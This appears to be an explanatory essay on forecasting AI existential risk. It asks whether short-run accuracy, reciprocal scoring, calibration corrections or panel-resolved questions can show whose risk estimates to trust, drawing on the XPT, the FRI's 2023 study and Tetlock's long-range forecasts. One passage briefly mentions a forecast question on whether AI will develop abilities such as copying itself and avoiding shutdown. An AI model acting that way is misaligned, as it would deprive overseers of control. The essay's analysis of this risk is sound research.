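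The margin of error has to be based on how much the improvement varies between questions, because everyone's forecasts on a question depend on the same outcome. Suppose a method improves the average score by 0.02, and its effect on individual questions has a standard deviation of 0.10. If 264 people answer 20 questions, treating all 5,280 forecasts as independent would give a standard error of about 0.001, far smaller than the improvement. Treating the 20 questions as the independent cases gives a standard error of about 0.022, slightly larger than the improvement. The analyst would need about 100 questions before the improvement was twice its standard error.

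Forecasts of the same quantity for different dates should count as one question in this calculation. For example, LEAP asks for the best FrontierMath score at the start of 2026, 2028 and 2031, and a person who is too low on one date will usually be too low on the others. Questions about related benchmarks and questions that resolve in the same year need similar treatment, so the analyst should report each year's results separately. Improving forecasts on 50 questions in a year of fast AI progress and 50 in a slow year is stronger evidence for a method than improving them on 100 questions in one fast year.

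## Can short-run accuracy show whose forecasts of AI risk to trust?

Short-run accuracy has not yet shown whose forecasts of AI risk to trust. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), participants' accuracy on near-term questions was almost unrelated to their estimates of the risk by 2100.

Forecasts of extinction can't build a track record of their own, because almost nobody would be left to score them if extinction happened. The XPT counted a catastrophe as extinction if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive. Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.0001 percent chance of causing this by 2030, 0.03 percent by 2050 and 0.38 percent by 2100. The median AI expert gave 0.02, 1.1 and 3 percent. Reaching 2050 without extinction from AI would also tell us little about whose forecasts to trust. The superforecasters gave that outcome a 99.97 percent chance and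 the experts gave it 98.9 percent, so it would raise the odds that the superforecasters were right, relative to the experts, by only about 1 percent.

Any correction to a respondent's forecasts of AI risk therefore has to be based on their forecasts on other questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes extending track-record methods to long horizons as an open problem.

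### The direct test

The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved XPT questions with their estimates of several risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The institute also sorted participants into quartiles by accuracy and compared the median risk estimate in each. This can reveal patterns that a correlation misses, such as low estimates from both the best and the worst forecasters. The institute gave each median a 95 percent bootstrap interval, which is calculated by repeatedly drawing random samples from the people in a quartile, allowing repeats, and finding the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the samples' medians. It concluded that accuracy was not consistently associated with any particular view of long-term risk.

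The test could have missed a moderate correlation. The table shows roughly how large a correlation must be for a study to detect it 80% of the time. The last column allows for noise in people's scores, using the reliability of 0.54 calculated earlier for 38 questions.

| Group | People | Correlation with measured accuracy | Correlation with lasting accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 169 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
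| Superforecasters | 88 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| AI experts | 29 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

These figures are optimistic because they are calculated as if everyone answered every question. The reliability is also a guess. If people's scores on any two questions correlate at 0.01 instead of 0.03, the last figure for all participants rises from 0.29 to about 0.40.

Even so, a correlation small enough to go undetected would do little to resolve the disagreement about risk. Suppose one standard deviation in people's risk estimates is a factor of ten. With a measured correlation of 0.21, keeping only the more accurate half of the panel would change its typical estimate by a factor of about 1.5. That is much smaller than the gap between experts and superforecasters, whose median estimates for extinction differ by a factor of eight, with the experts' being higher.

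The mix of subjects is a bigger problem, since only some of the 38 questions were about AI. The experts forecast the AI benchmarks more accurately than the superforecasters did, so a score based only on those benchmarks would have favoured the experts, who also gave higher estimates of AI risk. However, that score would have been based on just four related results.

Short-run questions also reveal little if both sides answer them the same way. The tournament's report, as quoted by a reader under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, describes surprisingly high agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators between the people most and least concerned about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, likewise found that strong believers in AI risk gave especially extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. They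 suggest that people more freely seek evidence that confirms their views when an outcome is less likely to embarrass them.

Other forecasters with good records don't share the superforecasters' low estimates. Another reader of the announcement names Metaculus and the forecasting group Samotsvety, both of which did well in a 2023 contest and see more AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader acknowledges that this is a tiny sample and that people in the same community influence one another.

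### Capabilities and catastrophe

Superforecasters greatly underestimated AI progress on benchmarks, but this doesn't show that they also underestimated the danger, because someone can expect very capable AI and still think it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

The Forecasting Research Institute studied this disagreement in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In spring 2023 it brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about it. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. At the end, the sceptics' median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12 percent and the concerned group's was 20 percent. (Existential catastrophe here includes an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation as well as extinction.)

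The two groups hardly differed on capabilities. The sceptics gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant areas, and the concerned group gave 88 percent. If only such AI could cause the catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe once it exists is roughly:

sceptics: 0.12% / 0.90 = 0.13%

concerned: 20% / 0.88 = 23%

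So if both groups were certain that powerful AI would arrive this century, almost the whole gap would remain. Dividing medians this way is only approximate, but the gap is far too large for the error to matter.

When powerful AI arrives may matter more than whether it does. After the XPT, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence exists by 2070. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the experts' from 2 to 6 percent. The experts' figure fell from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times. (These starting figures differ from the earlier ones because only some participants answered the follow-up survey. The wording of the extinction question also changed slightly.)

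There is a good case for raising the superforecasters' estimates at least somewhat. Some XPT teams gave slow progress as a reason for low risk, arguing for example that AI would not keep improving as developers made models larger. The sceptics in the 2023 study also tended to assume that the world changes slowly. If this assumption caused their errors on benchmarks, it may have lowered their risk estimates too. The sceptics' long-run view was also much less reassuring than the 0.12 percent figure. They gave a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or very low well-being within a thousand years, compared with 40 percent in the concerned group. Their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. If the sceptics are wrong mainly about the speed of change, some of the danger they expect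 in later centuries would fall in this century instead.

Many reasons for low estimates of AI risk have little to do with the pace of progress. XPT participants argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, that millions of people live in remote places, and that people would defend themselves. They also expected AI to help with security, and governments to regulate it. A high score on a mathematics benchmark is little evidence for or against these arguments. Visible progress can even lower people's estimates of the risk. Of the six concerned participants who lowered theirs during the 2023 study, three said one reason was that policymakers and the public had started to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

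I think the case for a small upward correction is stronger than the case for none, but nobody has the data to calculate its size.

The best shared test that the 2023 participants found would settle only a small part of their dispute. The test is whether METR or a similar group will find by 2030 that AI has developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Learning about progress in many ordinary capabilities, or about AI's near-term economic effects, would narrow it even less. Accurate forecasts of AI in 2030 may therefore give little reason to trust a forecaster's estimate for 2100.

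### Correcting very small probabilities

Even an analyst who knew which way to correct a risk estimate would have trouble deciding how far to move it. The table applies four corrections to the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, the experts' 3 percent and, for comparison, an ordinary forecast of 20 percent. All four corrections use the log-odds function described earlier, and Turner and colleagues estimated the last one from geopolitical forecasts.

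| Correction | 20% becomes | 3% becomes | 0.38% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of 1.0 | 40% | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Slope of 1.5 | 11% | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| Slope of 0.5 | 33% | 15% | 5.8% |
| Slope of 1.16, shift of −0.70 | 9% | 0.9% | 0.08% |

The highest corrected value is about 4.5 times the lowest for the 20 percent forecast and about 250 times the lowest for the 0.38 percent forecast. The slope causes most of this difference because it multiplies the log-odds, which are −1.4 at 20 percent but −5.6 at 0.38 percent. If the estimated slope is off by 0.1, a 20 percent forecast changes by about two percentage points, while a 0.38 percent forecast changes by a factor of about 1.7.

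Nobody has estimated any of these corrections on events as rare as extinction. A slope that fits forecasts between 5 and 95 percent may not hold at 0.38 percent, which is almost twice as far from 50 percent on the log-odds scale as 5 percent is. If events that forecasters put at 0.38 percent actually happen 1 percent of the time, an analyst checking the slope would need about 300 unrelated questions just to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one such event.

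The stated probabilities may also depend heavily on how the organisers ask for them. Grace and colleagues describe an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on the form of the question. The estimates were much lower when people first saw example odds for other unlikely events. Six orders of magnitude is about 14 in log-odds, far larger than a correction of 1.0.

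Specialists are probably less sensitive to the wording than the public. Grace and colleagues note that AI researchers who had thought more about the risks gave higher estimates, so more examples of rare events seem unlikely to lower their answers much. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute made a similar argument in the discussion of the XPT, adding that superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But a reader replied that an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would still change the risk estimates greatly. An organiser could test for such an effect by randomly giving experts different versions of the question, which would probably be more useful than correcting their answers.

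### Forecasts made decades ahead

Open Philanthropy points out that few old long-range forecasts are precise enough to score. One exception is a set of geopolitical forecasts that Philip Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. He asked small groups of specialists and other well-educated people about events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the answers in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, after the last of those dates had passed.

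They found that expertise helped in forecasting nuclear proliferation but not border changes. Specialists in nuclear proliferation had an average Brier score of 0.034 when forecasting which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, compared with 0.057 for non-specialists. On changes to national borders, specialists scored 0.097 and non-specialists 0.092, a difference that chance could easily explain. As forecasts looked further ahead, errors also grew about 2.5 times faster on borders than on proliferation.

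This is some evidence that skill can last for decades. The proliferation specialists' Brier score rose from 0.02 at five years to only 0.05 at 25 years, where always predicting no change would have scored about 0.12. But Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they had only 13 participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They also compared groups with different expertise, not individuals with different track records.

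The question about nuclear war is closer to AI risk. In 1997, the proliferation specialists gave lower probabilities that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat within 10 years and within 25 years. They scored better because no nuclear weapon was used in combat in either period.

| Period from 1997 | Proliferation specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
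| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

Knowing which group forecast more accurately over 25 years hardly helps with the rest of the century, because the two groups gave almost the same forecasts for 50 and 100 years.

The better scores may also have been luck. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists' Brier score on the question would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. Whoever gives the lowest probability of a catastrophe has the best record until it happens. The researchers recommend the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident misses more heavily, to discourage forecasters from dismissing such risks. But it would not change the order of the forecasters in the years before a catastrophe.

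The study can't show whether anyone can distinguish a 0.1 percent chance from a 1 percent chance. Participants had to answer in steps of ten percentage points and round anything closer to zero than to 10 percent down to zero, so 65 percent of their answers were zero.

### Scoring people on what others will say

Some researchers have tried to identify good long-range forecasters without waiting for outcomes. The XPT used reciprocal scoring for questions about dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast. Those whose predictions came closest got the highest scores.

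Reciprocal scoring relies on the idea that a person who can't coordinate with the others should expect careful people to reach roughly the right answer, so the best way to predict their answer is to work out the right one. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews an experiment that tested this on 1,284 people recruited online, randomly assigned to reciprocal scoring, ordinary scoring against the outcomes, or neither. On ten forecasting tasks, people under reciprocal scoring were significantly more accurate than those with neither kind of scoring. They were slightly but not significantly less accurate than people scored against the outcomes, and they spent as much time on the questions and consulted as many sources.

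That experiment tested whether reciprocal scoring makes people try harder. The scores can show whom to trust only if people who predict others' forecasts well also predict the world well. Hadshar reports some evidence of this for short-range forecasts, but it is unclear whether it holds over decades.

If high reciprocal scores do show whose forecasts to trust, they would favour low estimates of AI risk. The table compares the XPT's median forecasts for 2100 with those of the fifth of each group with the highest reciprocal scores. Catastrophe means more than 10 percent of people dying within five years.

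| Group | Catastrophe, everyone | Catastrophe, top fifth | Extinction, everyone | Extinction, top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 1.82% | 0.38% | 0.088% |
| AI experts | 12% | 3% | 3% | 0.24% |

The top fifth of the AI experts was only five people, so its median is a single person's answer. But according to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, people who better predicted others' answers gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source, not just AI.

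Reciprocal scoring rewards knowing the consensus, whether or not the consensus is right. If everyone underestimates a risk, the person who best predicts their answers gets the top score. Superforecasters may also know one another's opinions unusually well. Hadshar notes that they are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts. Superforecasters had higher reciprocal scores than the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts.

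The link with low risk estimates could also arise because people assume that others think as they do. Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts of it. Since a few people gave estimates far above the median, this assumption would lower the scores of those with the highest estimates even if their views were correct. It doesn't easily explain why the best-scoring superforecasters put extinction at 0.088 percent, below the median of both groups, but that top fifth had only 16 people, so chance may have contributed.

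Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, used a similar measure in a survey of 67 experts on digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. They asked participants to predict their peers' answers about when such systems will exist and how many people will believe in them, and examined how accuracy on these predictions related to participants' own forecasts. They warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds likely or important. Participants who predicted their peers' answers well therefore showed knowledge of this group's opinions, which may differ from those of experts in general.

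### Corrections that need no past outcomes

Other methods use people's beliefs about one another's forecasts to correct the combined forecast. *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs* (Peker and Wilkening, 2025) starts from a problem with extremizing, which means pushing an average forecast away from 50 percent. This makes sense if people would say 50 percent without any evidence, but it can make the forecast worse if they share a different starting point.

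Peker and Wilkening therefore estimate the shared starting point from what each person expects the average forecast to be, and push the combined forecast away from that. People with unusual evidence will generally expect others, who lack it, to stay closer to the starting point. With p as the panel's forecast and q as the starting point, a simple version on the log-odds scale would be:

logit(p′) = logit(q) + g × (logit(p) − logit(q))

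Suppose a panel puts a risk at 3 percent and g is 1.5. The direction of the correction then depends on the starting point. Ordinary extremizing sets q at 50 percent and lowers the forecast to 0.5 percent. If the estimated starting point is 1 percent, the panel's evidence has raised its forecast, and the correction raises it further, to about 5 percent. If the starting point is 10 percent, the correction lowers the forecast to 1.6 percent.

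In experimental prediction tasks, Peker and Wilkening found that their method improved calibration and handled biased starting points. It needs no past data, so an organiser could apply it to a single question about extinction. But nobody could check the estimated starting point, and at such low probabilities a small error in it would matter a lot.

*Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (2021) describes a related approach by Liu and colleagues, surrogate scoring rules, which scores individual forecasts without knowing the outcomes. The analyst uses other people's answers to build a stand-in for the outcome and allows for how often the stand-in is likely to be wrong. Liu and colleagues tested how closely these scores matched other measures of forecast quality. An error shared by the whole panel is harder to allow for because it also distorts the stand-in. AI forecasters have made large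 errors of this kind.

### The dispute over LEAP's panel-resolved questions

LEAP also uses people's opinions by letting its panel settle some questions. In 2030, panellists will vote on whether AI progress has been slow, moderate or rapid. On average, experts expected 23 percent of them to choose the rapid scenario. The organisers at first described this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress.

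*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objects that this is a forecast of a vote share, from which readers can't work out a probability. For example, two panellists could both answer 20 percent while disagreeing about how likely rapid progress is. Ana gives it a 20 percent chance. She expects 80 percent of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens and 5 percent if it doesn't, so her expected share is 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 5 = 20 percent. Ben gives rapid progress no chance. He is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 20 percent of the panel to call it rapid anyway.

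The organisers' revised wording refers to the share of panellists. The answers still have some value, because the panel will vote after seeing five more years of progress, whereas reciprocal scoring relies on what people believe now. A vote share is also close to a probability if the forecaster expects the panel to be nearly unanimous. But an analyst who treated Ana's and Ben's answers as the same forecast would correct them in the same way, even though Ana and Ben hold very different views.

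LEAP's question about when most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists avoids this problem, since its answer is the date of a definite event. An organiser could ask a similar question about risk, such as how likely it is that the panel's median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 will be above 3 percent in 2030. The result would probably interest both sides, because in the 2023 study one of the most informative questions for both sceptics and concerned participants was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk. Good forecasts on this question would identify people who understand where expert opinion is heading, which is useful to know, but those people could still be wrong about the risk.
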